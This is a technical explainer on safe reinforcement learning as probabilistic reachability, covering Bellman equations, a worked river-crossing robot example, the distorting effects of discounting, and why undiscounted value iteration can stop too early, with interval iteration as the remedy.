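# Safe reinforcement learning as probabilistic reachability: goal states, safety limits and undiscounted value iteration

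## Markov decision processes, goal states and safety limits

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also avoid harmful situations or enter them only rarely. Probabilistic reachability, a concept from the automatic verification of computer systems, can describe both aims. The designer marks some states as goals and others as unsafe, then considers the probability that the agent reaches a goal and the probability that it enters an unsafe state.

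### The model

Both fields describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model from 1950s operations research. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions $A(s)$ available in each state $s$, and a probability $P(s,a,s')$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot on a grid. The states are its coordinates, and the actions include moves in the four compass directions. A move east may take the robot one square east, but with some probability the navigation fails and the robot ends up to the north instead. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters, such as whether the robot has already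 opened a door.

A run is the resulting sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, which may be infinite. A policy (also called a "scheduler" or "adversary") is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the general definition in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021), which uses the term "strategy", the rule may depend on the whole run so far and may choose at random. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomises. Once a policy is fixed, the probability of any finite stretch of a run is the product of the probabilities of the choices and transitions along it. These products determine the probabilities of events that concern infinite runs, such as "the robot eventually reaches its dock".

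A reward function $R$ attaches a number to each state. In the usual objective of reinforcement learning, as Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) set it out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs that $\pi$ produces, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its original size. The value of a state under $\pi$ is the same expected sum taken from that state onwards, and the value function gives this value for every state. Discounting expresses a preference for earlier rewards. It also keeps an infinite sum of bounded rewards finite and guarantees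 that the equation for the best possible values has exactly one solution.

### From rewards to probabilities

The reach-avoid probability of a policy is the probability that a run enters a goal state without first entering an unsafe state. If the model has no unsafe states, this is the reachability probability of the goal. To calculate it using rewards, the modeller makes goal and unsafe states of the MDP absorbing, so a run that enters one stays there whatever the agent does. The reward is 1 when a run first enters a goal state and 0 at every other step. Rewards are not discounted, so $\gamma = 1$.

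Consider what a single run can now earn. If it reaches a goal, it collects 1 and then sits there collecting nothing more. If it enters an unsafe state first, it can never get out to reach a goal, and its total is 0. If it wanders forever and enters neither, its total is also 0. The total is therefore 1 on exactly the successful runs and 0 on all the others, and the average of a quantity that takes only the values 1 and 0 is the probability that it equals 1:

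$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total reward}] = 1 \cdot \Pr{}_\pi(\text{goal before unsafe}) + 0 \cdot \Pr{}_\pi(\text{otherwise}).$$

Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, reach the same identity without absorbing states, for tasks with a deadline of $T$ steps. They write the probability as the expectation of

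$$\sum_{j=0}^{T}\left(\prod_{i=0}^{j-1} \mathbb{1}[s_i \text{ is neither goal nor unsafe}]\right)\mathbb{1}[s_j \text{ is a goal}],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The product stays at 1 until the run touches a goal or an unsafe state and drops to 0 afterwards, so at most one term of the sum survives. Written this way, the payment at step $j$ depends on the whole history. Absorbing states store the relevant part of that history in the state itself, and that is why an ordinary sum of rewards then suffices.

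The agent collects the reward only once, because a reward of 1 for every step in a goal would make the undiscounted total of every successful run infinite. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, do give a reward at every step in a goal, but they average the rewards over time instead of adding them up. A run that ends in a goal has a long-run average of 1 and any other run has an average of 0, so the expected average is again the reach-avoid probability.

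A drawback of absorbing goal states is that the model leaves out whatever happens after success. A drone that touches its landing pad and then tips off the roof still counts as a success. A designer who wants to rule this out has to define the goal more narrowly, for instance as "on the pad with the rotors stopped".

With discounting, the expected return would no longer equal the probability of reaching the target. As *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) points out, a discounted learner credits a run that first visits the target at step $k$ with $\gamma^k$ instead of 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a route that is certain to arrive after 100 steps is worth 0.37, while a two-step route that arrives with probability 0.5 is worth 0.49, so the discounted agent chooses the less reliable route.

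### The two equations

Let $V(s)$ be the highest reach-avoid probability that any policy achieves from state $s$. It satisfies a Bellman equation, the standard name for an equation that expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors:

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal state,} \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is an unsafe state,} \\ \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

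For each action, the sum averages the probability of success over the states the action may lead to, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. The rewards no longer appear in the equation, except as the 1 on the first line.

The mirror image concerns harm. Let $W(s)$ be the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever entering an unsafe state from $s$:

$$W(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is an unsafe state,} \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal state,} \\ \min_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,W(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

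$W$ is useful before the agent has learned anything. If its value at the starting state exceeds the risk the designer will accept, no policy can meet the requirement.

$V$ and $W$ need not add up to 1, because a run may neither reach the goal nor violate a safety limit. An agent that can stand still in a safe place has $W = 0$, but doing so will not get it to the goal. The policy that attains $V$ may also be quite different from the policy that attains $W$.

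Value iteration is the most common method for solving either equation. For $V$, the algorithm starts with 1 on the goal states and 0 everywhere else, puts these values into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeats. After $n$ rounds, each value is the highest probability of reaching a goal safely within $n$ steps, so the values rise towards $V$ from below. In the tutorial *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the fact that some deterministic, memoryless policy always attains the maximum probability, and another attains the minimum. This makes the problem much more tractable, because the agent doesn't need to randomise or remember earlier states.

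Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the Bellman equation may have several solutions, and the true probabilities are the smallest of them, as Xuan and Wang (2026) stress in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*. The extra solutions arise from states where the agent can remain forever.

Both equations contain $P$, and someone who has the full table of these probabilities can plan, which means calculating a policy before the agent acts. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not have the table. It has to act, in the world or in a simulator, and infer from the states that follow which actions are good, so its answer after finitely many trials may be wrong.

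### Three problems to solve

Designers combine these probabilities in three ways, and the choice affects what the agent does.

The simplest objective is to maximise only the reach-avoid probability. An agent with this objective treats a crash and an endless wait alike, since both earn 0. It therefore prefers a policy that reaches the goal in 90% of runs and crashes in the other 10% to one that reaches the goal in 89% and waits forever without crashing in the other 11%. This ranking is wrong when a crash is much worse than a delay.

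A designer may instead require the reach-avoid probability to be at least some threshold $p$, and let the agent pursue another aim within that constraint. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach with cost as the other aim. From states where some policy meets the threshold, the agent minimises cost while still meeting it; from all other states, it prioritises raising the probability.

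The last possibility limits harm alone. The agent maximises some other reward, such as the discounted sum $J(\pi)$, under the condition

$$\Pr{}_\pi(\text{ever enter an unsafe state}) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the risk limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues study this problem, and they allow policies with memory for a technical reason: the reward is discounted and the risk is not, and with that mismatch a memoryless policy may fail to be optimal.

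Memory can matter even without discounting. Omidi and colleagues use a three-state model to show how badly memoryless policies can do when the reward is reaching the goal and the risk is limited. In the starting state, the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or try. Suppose, for example, that a try leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.9, takes it to the goal with probability 0.09 and takes it to the unsafe state with probability 0.01. An agent that keeps trying ends at the goal with probability 0.9 and in the unsafe state with probability 0.1. If the risk limit is 0.09, this agent exceeds it. A memoryless policy can only fix some probability of trying at each step. If that probability is above zero, however small, the agent eventually reaches either the goal or the unsafe state, and its total risk is still 0.1. The only memoryless policy within the limit never tries, so it reaches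 the goal with probability 0.

Omidi and colleagues have the agent choose at random once, at the start, either to keep trying until it succeeds or fails (with probability 0.9) or to wait forever (with probability 0.1). This lowers the risk to 0.09 and gives a 0.81 probability of success. By making each try safer and tightening the limit to match, they can bring the gap between the two kinds of policy arbitrarily close to 1.

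The lottery meets the limit only on average over the draw: an agent that has drawn "try" runs a risk of 0.1, which is above the limit. Counting attempts avoids this problem and works almost as well. An agent that tries at most 21 times and then gives up succeeds with probability about 0.80, and its remaining risk never exceeds the limit.

### Writing the requirements as formulas

Verification researchers write such requirements in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing events over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs, and three of its operators are enough to express all the requirements so far.

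- F, "eventually": F *dock* is true of a run in which the robot sooner or later reaches its dock.
- G, "always": G *on-road* is true of a run in which the vehicle is on the road at every step.
- U, "until": ¬*hazard* U *goal*, where ¬ means "not", is true of a run in which the robot reaches the goal and keeps clear of the hazard up to that moment.

The "until" formula expresses the reach-avoid event. It requires the robot to reach the goal, so a robot that avoids the hazard forever but never arrives does not satisfy it, though it would satisfy the "weak until" formula. "Always" can be expressed using "eventually", because a run is always safe exactly when it does not eventually become unsafe. The probability of permanent safety is therefore 1 minus the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

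Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds a threshold operator, which turns a statement about runs into a statement about their probability. The formula P≥0.99 [G ¬*unsafe*] means that the agent never enters an unsafe state with probability at least 99%, a risk limit of $\delta = 0.01$. Temporal operators such as F and G can also include deadlines. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example P≥0.8 [F≤10 *goal*], which means that a robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8.

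An MDP leaves the choice of actions open, so a threshold formula needs a convention about which policies must meet its bound. *The P operator*, a manual page for the formula-checking program PRISM, states that the formula is true of an MDP only if every possible policy meets the bound. This is the right reading for certifying a system whatever its controller does. Building a controller requires just one policy that meets the bound, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the search for it strategy synthesis. In PRISM, the query Pmax=? [¬*hazard* U *goal*] returns the highest reach-avoid probability, $V$ at the starting state, and the program can also produce a policy that attains it. For longer formulas, such as "visit the pharmacy and then the ward", the state must also record how much of the formula the run has already fulfilled.

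## A robot crossing a river: the reduction worked by hand

The river crossing below is an invented example with four states, few enough that we can solve both Bellman equations on paper. I chose probabilities that keep the arithmetic short.

A delivery robot stands at A, on the near bank of a half-frozen river, and its depot lies on the far bank. The robot has three actions at A.

- *Ice*: it drives straight across. With probability 0.9 it reaches the depot in one step, and with probability 0.1 it breaks through into the water.
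- *Bridge*: it crosses upstream and arrives with certainty at B, a spot on the far bank.
- *Wait*: it stays at A.

A slippery path runs from B beside the water to the depot, and the robot's only action at B is to walk. At each step it stays at B with probability 0.5, reaches the depot with probability 0.48, and slides into the water with probability 0.02. The depot is the goal state and the water is the unsafe state, and both are absorbing. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the depot, and $\gamma = 1$.

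This model is small enough to compare the two routes directly. The ice route succeeds with probability 0.90. On the bridge route, each step from B ends the walk with probability 0.50 and ends it at the depot with probability 0.48, so the route succeeds with probability 0.48/0.50 = 0.96. Value iteration computes the same probabilities without listing the routes.

### Value iteration from zero

The algorithm starts with a value of 1 at the depot and 0 everywhere else. In the first round, B gets 0.48, the chance of reaching the depot from there in one step. In the second round, it gets 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.72, because half of the time the robot is still at B after one step and has another 0.48 chance of reaching the depot. Each further round halves the gap to 0.96, so after $n$ rounds the value of B is $0.96\,(1 - 2^{-n})$.

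Each round compares three numbers at A. The ice is always worth 0.90, the bridge is worth B's value from the previous round, and waiting is worth A's value from the previous round.

| Round | Value of B | Ice | Bridge | Wait | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
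| 5 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.945 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.9525 | 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.93 | 0.945 |
| Limit | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The value of A stays at 0.90 for five rounds. The bridge becomes as good as the ice in round 5 and better in round 6, once B's value has risen enough. A program that checked only A's value for changes might stop before then with the wrong answer.

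The early rounds do give correct answers for a robot with a deadline. With four steps left before nightfall, it should take the ice, because the bridge would use one step and leave three for the path, which has only a 0.84 probability of success within three steps. With five steps left, the two routes are equally good, and with six or more the robot should take the bridge.

Without a deadline, the bottom row of the table applies. Its entries for the three actions follow the definition of Brázdil and colleagues, in which the value of an action is the probability of success if the agent takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards:

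$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s').$$

The ice gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. The bridge gives the value of B, 0.96, and waiting gives the value of A itself, also 0.96.

### Which actions a risk limit leaves open

Let $W$ be the lowest achievable probability of entering the water. At B the robot has no choice, so $W(B) = 0.02 + 0.5\,W(B)$, which gives $W(B) = 0.04$. At A the robot can stay where it is, so $W(A) = 0$.

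To get from these values to permitted actions, the designer averages $W$ over the states that each action may lead to. The result is the least risk still achievable once the robot has taken the action:

- ice: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10
- bridge: $W(B)$ = 0.04
- wait: $W(A)$ = 0

Suppose the risk limit is $\delta = 0.05$. This rules out the ice, because choosing it carries a risk of at least 0.10 even if the robot acts perfectly afterwards. The bridge and waiting are still allowed. The best success probability among these actions is still 0.96, so the limit doesn't reduce the robot's best chance of success in this example.

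A robot that never leaves A satisfies the risk limit. If the designer asked for the lowest possible risk instead, the robot would have to stay at A, because waiting is the only action there with a risk of 0. The specification therefore also needs a goal, or some other reward, that favors moving.

Value iteration that starts from zero and stops early can underestimate $W$ and so let dangerous actions through. The estimate of the risk at B, for example, rises through 0.02, 0.03 and 0.035 towards 0.04. With a limit of 0.03, a program that stopped after two rounds would let the robot onto the bridge, although the true risk is 0.04. Underestimating $V$ is less serious because it only makes the designer too pessimistic about the chance of success. To avoid underestimating the risk, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues base their safety guarantee on an upper bound for $W$, which they compute with variants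 of value iteration.

Removing actions one by one is also cruder than limiting the risk of a whole policy. A robot that took the ice one time in six and the bridge otherwise would have a risk of exactly 0.05, yet the filter forbids the ice. With a limit of 0.02, the filter also removes the bridge, so the robot can only wait. A single random choice at the start, like the one Omidi and colleagues use, does better. If the robot takes the bridge with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays at A for good, its risk is 0.02 and its chance of success is 0.48.

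Omidi and colleagues give a six-state example with a risk limit of 0.15, in which a cautious memoryless policy reaches the goal with probability 0.38. Starting with a riskier policy and switching to the cautious one at a random moment raises that probability to 0.54 within the same limit.

The filter can also allow too much risk in longer tasks. Several actions that each pass the test may together exceed the limit, so a controller must track how much of the limit the agent has already used. This problem does not arise in the river example because the robot makes only one risky choice.

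### Why waiting looks as good as crossing

A natural way to get a policy from the final values is to take an action with the highest value in every state. The robot has no choice to make at B. At A, taking the bridge and waiting both have value 0.96, so the rule allows either. But taking the bridge succeeds with probability 0.96, while always waiting succeeds with probability 0.

The arithmetic is correct. The 0.96 for waiting is the value of waiting once and acting optimally afterwards, and without discounting, a single wait doesn't lower the value. But a memoryless policy that waits at A will wait there at every step, so it never goes on to act optimally.

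*Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the same problem with a nuclear reactor. An operator who wants the highest probability of a successful shutdown can assign a reward of 1 to the shutdown state and a cost of 0 to every action. The operator then doesn't have to estimate a penalty for a failed shutdown, which would be difficult. But this also creates zero-cost loops, such as inserting the control rods and raising them again. Kolobov and colleagues show that a policy can choose a highest-valued action at every step and still repeat such a loop forever.

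B also has a loop, since the robot often fails to get anywhere on the path, but this loop is harmless because the robot cannot choose to stay. Each attempt to walk gives it an even chance of leaving. A loop matters only if the agent can stay in it for as long as it likes. Such a loop is called an "end component". *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a set of states and actions where none of the actions can lead out of the set and the agent can travel from any state in the set to any other using only those actions. A with the action of waiting is an end component, but B with walking is not.

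This end component is the source of the extra solutions to the Bellman equation, which at A reads

$$V(A) = \max\{0.90,\ 0.96,\ V(A)\},$$

and every number from 0.96 to 1 satisfies it. At $V(A) = 1$, waiting even appears strictly better than the bridge, with nothing to support its value except the assumed value of A. Value iteration from zero climbs only as far as 0.96, but if it started from 1 at A, it would stay there forever.

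This problem does not arise with the value table for risk. To minimise the probability of reaching a state, Forejt and colleagues take a best-valued action in every state, but they warn that "more care is required" for maximum probabilities. In the river example, waiting at A has a risk of 0, and a robot that waits there forever does achieve that risk because it stays dry.

### Choosing an action that makes progress

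To fix this, we choose, among the tied actions, one that makes progress towards the goal. Kolobov and colleagues do this by constructing the policy backwards, starting with a set that contains only the goal states. They find a state outside the set from which a best-valued action has some chance of leading into it, record that action, and add the state. They repeat this until the set contains every state they need. In the river example, the algorithm adds B first, because walking from B may lead to the depot. It adds A next, with the bridge as its action, because the bridge leads to B. It never chooses waiting, because waiting leads only to A, which is not yet in the set when the algorithm chooses an action for it.

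Restricting the choice to best-valued actions matters as much as requiring progress. At A, crossing the ice makes the most progress, with a 0.9 chance of reaching the depot at once, but it would lower the robot's chance of success from 0.96 to 0.90.

Actions that keep the value and make progress are enough to reach the depot with the best possible probability. Under a policy that takes only best-valued actions, the average of $V$ over the robot's possible positions stays at 0.96 from one step to the next. If the policy also gives the robot some chance of getting closer to the depot from every state with a positive value, then with probability 1 the robot ends up either at the depot, where $V$ is 1, or in a state where $V$ is 0. The average is still 0.96, so the robot reaches the depot with probability 0.96. A robot that always waits also keeps the average at 0.96, but only because it stays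 at A, so it never reaches the depot.

Forejt and colleagues build the policy while value iteration is running. They record an action for each state and replace it only when the state's value strictly improves. At A, the program records the ice in round 1. Waiting has the same value in round 2, but the value of A doesn't rise, so the program keeps the ice. In round 6 the value rises to 0.93 and the program records the bridge. From then on waiting is always worth slightly less than the bridge, because its value depends on the value of A one round earlier, which depends on B two rounds earlier. The two tie only in the limit, or once rounding removes the difference, and a tie doesn't change the recorded action.

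Policy iteration, which Forejt and colleagues also describe, evaluates a complete policy, switches to better actions where it finds them, and repeats. Suppose it starts with the policy of always waiting. The robot's chance of success is then 0 from A and 0.96 from B, so at A waiting is worth 0, the ice 0.90 and the bridge 0.96. The algorithm switches to the bridge, after which A is worth 0.96 and waiting ties again. If the algorithm also switched on ties, it could go back to waiting, calculate that A was worth 0, return to the bridge, and repeat this forever. Their version prevents this by changing an action only for a strict improvement.

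Someone who receives a policy and a claimed probability may want to check them without repeating the calculation. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) pair each claimed value with a whole number that bounds the state's distance from the goal. For the river, the values are 0.96 at both A and B, and the distances are 2 at A, 1 at B and 0 at the depot. At A and B, the checker looks for an action that meets two conditions. The average value of the next states must be at least the value claimed for the current one, and the action must have some chance of leading to a state whose distance is smaller by at least 1. The bridge meets both conditions at A and walking meets them at B, so 0.96 is a valid lower bound on the best chance of success.

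Now suppose somebody claims a value of 1 for A. Taking the bridge gives only 0.96, which leaves waiting as the only other action. Waiting leads back to A, so the distance of A would have to be smaller than itself. No finite number satisfies this, so the checker rejects the claim.

A simpler safeguard for a single policy is to calculate its own chance of success. The *Adversaries* page of the PRISM manual notes that this gives one value per state. For the waiting robot, the value at A is 0, not 0.96, which reveals the error.

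All these repairs ensure that the robot eventually crosses, but the undiscounted objective doesn't penalise delay. A robot that waits with probability 0.999 at each step and otherwise takes the bridge also succeeds with probability 0.96, after an average of 999 waits. In *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) addresses this by first maximising the probability of reaching the goal and then, among the policies that achieve the maximum, minimising the average cost of the runs that succeed. If each step has a cost of 1, taking the bridge at once needs 3 steps on average, fewer than any policy that waits first. The ice needs only 1 step, but the first criterion excludes it because it gives a lower probability of reaching the goal.

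With this ranking, the designer does not have to decide how much probability of success to trade for speed. If the designer instead subtracted a penalty $k$ for every step from the reward of 1, the ice would be worth $0.90 - k$ and the bridge $0.96 - 3k$, so the robot would choose the ice for any penalty above 0.03. Teichteil-Königsbuch gives a more extreme example, with a dead end and one action of negative cost. The policy with the lowest expected cost reaches the goal in 5% of runs, although two other policies reach it in 95%.

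### What discounting does to the choice

Discounting is the more common way to make an agent reach its goal sooner, and it breaks the tie. With discounting, waiting at A is worth $\gamma$ times the value of A, which is always less than the value of the best action there. But discounting can also favour a shorter, less reliable route, as in the earlier comparison of a 100-step route with a two-step one, and in the river it can send the robot onto the ice.

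Since success at step $T$ is worth only $\gamma^T$, the ice is worth $0.9\gamma$. The bridge takes one step and the path takes at least one more, which gives

$$\gamma \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.48 \cdot 0.5^{\,k-1}\,\gamma^{k} = \frac{0.48\,\gamma^2}{1 - 0.5\,\gamma}.$$

The ice has the higher value whenever $0.9\,(1 - 0.5\gamma) > 0.48\gamma$, which simplifies to $\gamma < 0.9/0.93$, or about 0.968. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the ice is worth 0.855 and the bridge 0.825, so the robot drives onto the ice. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the ice is worth 0.891 and the bridge 0.932, so it takes the bridge. For both values of $\gamma$, the chance of success is 0.90 on the ice and 0.96 on the bridge.

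Whether the robot at $\gamma = 0.95$ is making a mistake depends on what the discount factor represents. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) interprets discounting as a random deadline that does not depend on what the agent does. In the river example, $\gamma = 0.95$ means that at every step there is a 5% chance that the run ends before the step takes effect. If the robot's battery fails this often, 0.855 and 0.825 are its true chances of reaching the depot, and the ice is the right choice. If the battery is sound, the designer has made the robot hurry because of a danger that does not exist, and it will end up in the water more often.

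The obvious response is to move $\gamma$ closer to 1. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves that the best discounted value of reaching a state approaches the undiscounted probability as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves a stronger kind of result for tasks specified in temporal logic. If the rewards are small enough and $\gamma$ is large enough, the policy that is best under discounting also has the highest probability of fulfilling the task. The proof uses the fact that a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic, memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. The required $\gamma$ depends on the size of this gap.

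It also depends on how long success takes. Make the path from B ten times slower, so that in each step the robot stays at B with probability 0.95, reaches the depot with probability 0.048 and slides into the water with probability 0.002. The bridge route still succeeds with probability 0.96, but the walk now takes 20 steps on average instead of 2. At $\gamma = 0.99$, which gave the right answer before, the bridge is worth only 0.791 against 0.891 for the ice. More generally, if the bridge route has an advantage of $g$ in its probability of success and the walk ends with probability $h$ at each step, the robot prefers the bridge only when

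$$\gamma > \frac{0.9}{0.9 + g\,h}.$$

With $g = 0.06$ and $h = 0.5$, this is the original threshold of 0.968. For the slower path, the threshold is about 0.9967. A designer who doesn't yet know how the routes compare, or how long they take, cannot tell which discount factor is high enough.

A related reversal occurs in tasks that never end. *DeepLTL* (2024), on learning from temporal-logic instructions, discusses an agent that must visit certain states again and again. One action is certain to lead into a cycle that keeps visiting them, while another leads into such a cycle with probability 0.99 and otherwise into a dead end. *DeepLTL* shows that ordinary discounting favours the action that may fail, and describes a remedy called eventual discounting, in which only the visits count towards the discount. A run in the river example has at most one rewarded visit, so a rule of this kind leaves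 the first arrival at its full value of 1 and restores the preference for the bridge.

Discounting makes the values for both success and harm too low, even when it doesn't change the choice of action. Underestimating success is the cautious error. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* uses the discounted value as a guaranteed lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, but notes that discounting can make this bound very conservative on long tasks. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a designer who required a value of at least 0.90 would reject the bridge, whose discounted value is 0.825, even though its true probability of success is 0.96.

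The same error is dangerous when estimating harm. Discounting at $\gamma = 0.95$ lowers the bridge's risk from 0.04 to about 0.034, so the bridge would appear to meet a limit of 0.035 that it actually exceeds. This is a reason to leave the risk undiscounted even if the designer discounts the reward.

With that division, the risk limit of 0.05 rules out the ice, which the robot would otherwise choose at $\gamma = 0.95$. Of the two remaining actions, the bridge is worth 0.825 and waiting 0.784, so the robot takes the bridge. The limit works here because a failed ice crossing enters an unsafe state. If a failed crossing instead left the robot stranded on an island, dry but unable to move, the ice would carry no risk as measured by $W$. The limit would then allow it, and at the same $\gamma$ the robot would choose the ice and end up stranded in 10% of its runs.

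## A loop with two exits: when undiscounted value iteration stops too early

In the river example, the value of A stayed at 0.90 for five rounds before it rose to its correct level. Programs commonly stop once a round changes every value by less than a small threshold. This rule limits the remaining error only when values are discounted, so undiscounted value iteration can report a probability that is far too low.

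### What discounting guarantees

If two tables of values differ by at most $D$ in every state, they differ by at most $\gamma D$ after a discounted Bellman update. This is because the update averages the values of the next states for each action and multiplies the average by $\gamma$, and choosing the best action cannot widen the difference. The update is therefore a contraction, meaning that it always brings two tables closer by at least a fixed factor below 1.

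The equation therefore has only one solution. A solution is a fixed point, a table that the update leaves unchanged. If there were two, the update would have to bring them closer together without changing either, which is impossible.

The contraction also gives an error bound. If the last round changed the values by at most $d$, the following rounds can change them by at most $\gamma d$, $\gamma^2 d$ and so on, and the remaining error is at most

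$$\gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \gamma^3 d + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.001$, this is 0.099. A designer who finds that too large can calculate in advance which threshold to use.

At $\gamma = 1$, the same argument shows only that the difference between two tables does not grow. Several solutions can then exist, and the error bound becomes $d + d + d + \dots$, which is infinite. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* that value iteration takes polynomial time for any fixed discount factor, but exponential time in the worst case without discounting.

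### A risk of one half, reported as 0.002

A machine has one working state and no choice of action. At each step it keeps running with probability 0.998, finishes its job with probability 0.001, and fails dangerously with probability 0.001. The two exits are equally likely, so the risk of harm is 0.5. Solving the Bellman equation $W = 0.001 + 0.998\,W$ gives the same risk, $W = 0.001/0.002 = 0.5$.

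Value iteration from zero computes the probability of harm within $n$ steps, which is

$$W_n = 0.5\,(1 - 0.998^n).$$

The first round raises the value from 0 to 0.001. The second adds 0.000998, which is below a threshold of 0.001, so the program stops and returns about 0.002. The machine actually does harm in half of its runs, so this estimate of the risk is too low by a factor of 250, and a designer with a risk limit of 0.01 would approve the machine.

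Each change in this loop is 0.998 times the one before, so the remaining error is always 0.998/0.002 = 499 times the last change. The loop therefore contracts, just as a discount factor of 0.998 would make it. But its rate depends on the model, so a designer doesn't automatically know it, as they would a discount factor they had chosen. In a model with a million states, many transitions may combine to make the process slow, and the rate can't be read from any single number in the model.

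A tighter threshold reduces the error but does not bound it. With a threshold of $10^{-6}$, the program stops in round 3,452 and is still wrong by about 0.0005, or 500 times the threshold. Some programs measure the change relative to the value, and with a relative threshold of 0.001, such a program would stop in round 550 and report 0.334. Most programs use a threshold of $10^{-6}$ by default, but Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) stress in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that it has no formal relation to the error of the result.

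The problem also occurs in widely used software. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) gave a small MDP with a maximum probability of 0.75 to PRISM and a similar program, Storm. Both returned 0.7248 with a threshold of $10^{-6}$ and 0.7497 with a threshold of $10^{-8}$.

Stopping early can also produce the wrong policy. Hartmanns and colleagues built an MDP in which the starting state lies between two chains of states, one ending at a goal and the other at a dead end. In the chains, the agent can *move* or *jump*. Moving takes it one state further with probability 0.5 and back to the start otherwise. Jumping takes it to the goal or the dead end with equal probability. The best policy jumps in the last state before the dead end, moves everywhere else, and reaches the goal with probability 2/3.

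Jumping has a value of 1/2 from the first round on. The value of moving spreads back from the goal one state at a time, halving at each state. With chains of length 20, plain value iteration in both Storm and a third program, mcsta, stopped at 0.500, the value of jumping. The lowest probability of reaching the same end is 1/3, but both programs reported 0.247. If that end were a hazard, they would have understated the lowest achievable risk by about a quarter.

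### Approaching the value from both sides

Haddad and Monmege proposed interval iteration, which adds a second sequence of values. The second sequence starts at 1 in every state whose value is still unknown and uses the same update. At every step, the first sequence gives a lower bound on the true value and the second gives an upper bound.

For the machine, the upper sequence is $0.5\,(1 + 0.998^n)$. The lower bound counts every run still going after $n$ steps as harmless, and the upper bound counts it as harmful, so the gap between them is the probability that the machine is still running, $0.998^n$.

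| Round | Lower bound on risk | Upper bound on risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.819 |
| 1,000 | 0.432 | 0.568 | 0.135 |
| 3,451 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |

In round 2, where the common rule stopped, the interval rules out almost no values for the risk. The gap takes 3,451 rounds to fall below 0.001. Quatmann and Katoen describe a version that returns the midpoint, whose error is at most half the gap, so 3,105 rounds are enough for an accuracy of 0.001. Their own example needed about 300,000 rounds for an accuracy of $10^{-6}$.

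A designer who only wants to check a risk limit can often stop sooner. With a limit of 0.05, the lower bound rises above the limit in round 53, so the designer can reject the machine. With a limit of 0.6, the upper bound drops below the limit in round 804, so the designer can approve the machine.

Approving a system always depends on the upper bound on its risk. Plain value iteration gives only a lower bound, so it can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough. A lower bound of 0.002, for example, is compatible with any risk from 0.002 to 1.

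### Loops that the agent never has to leave

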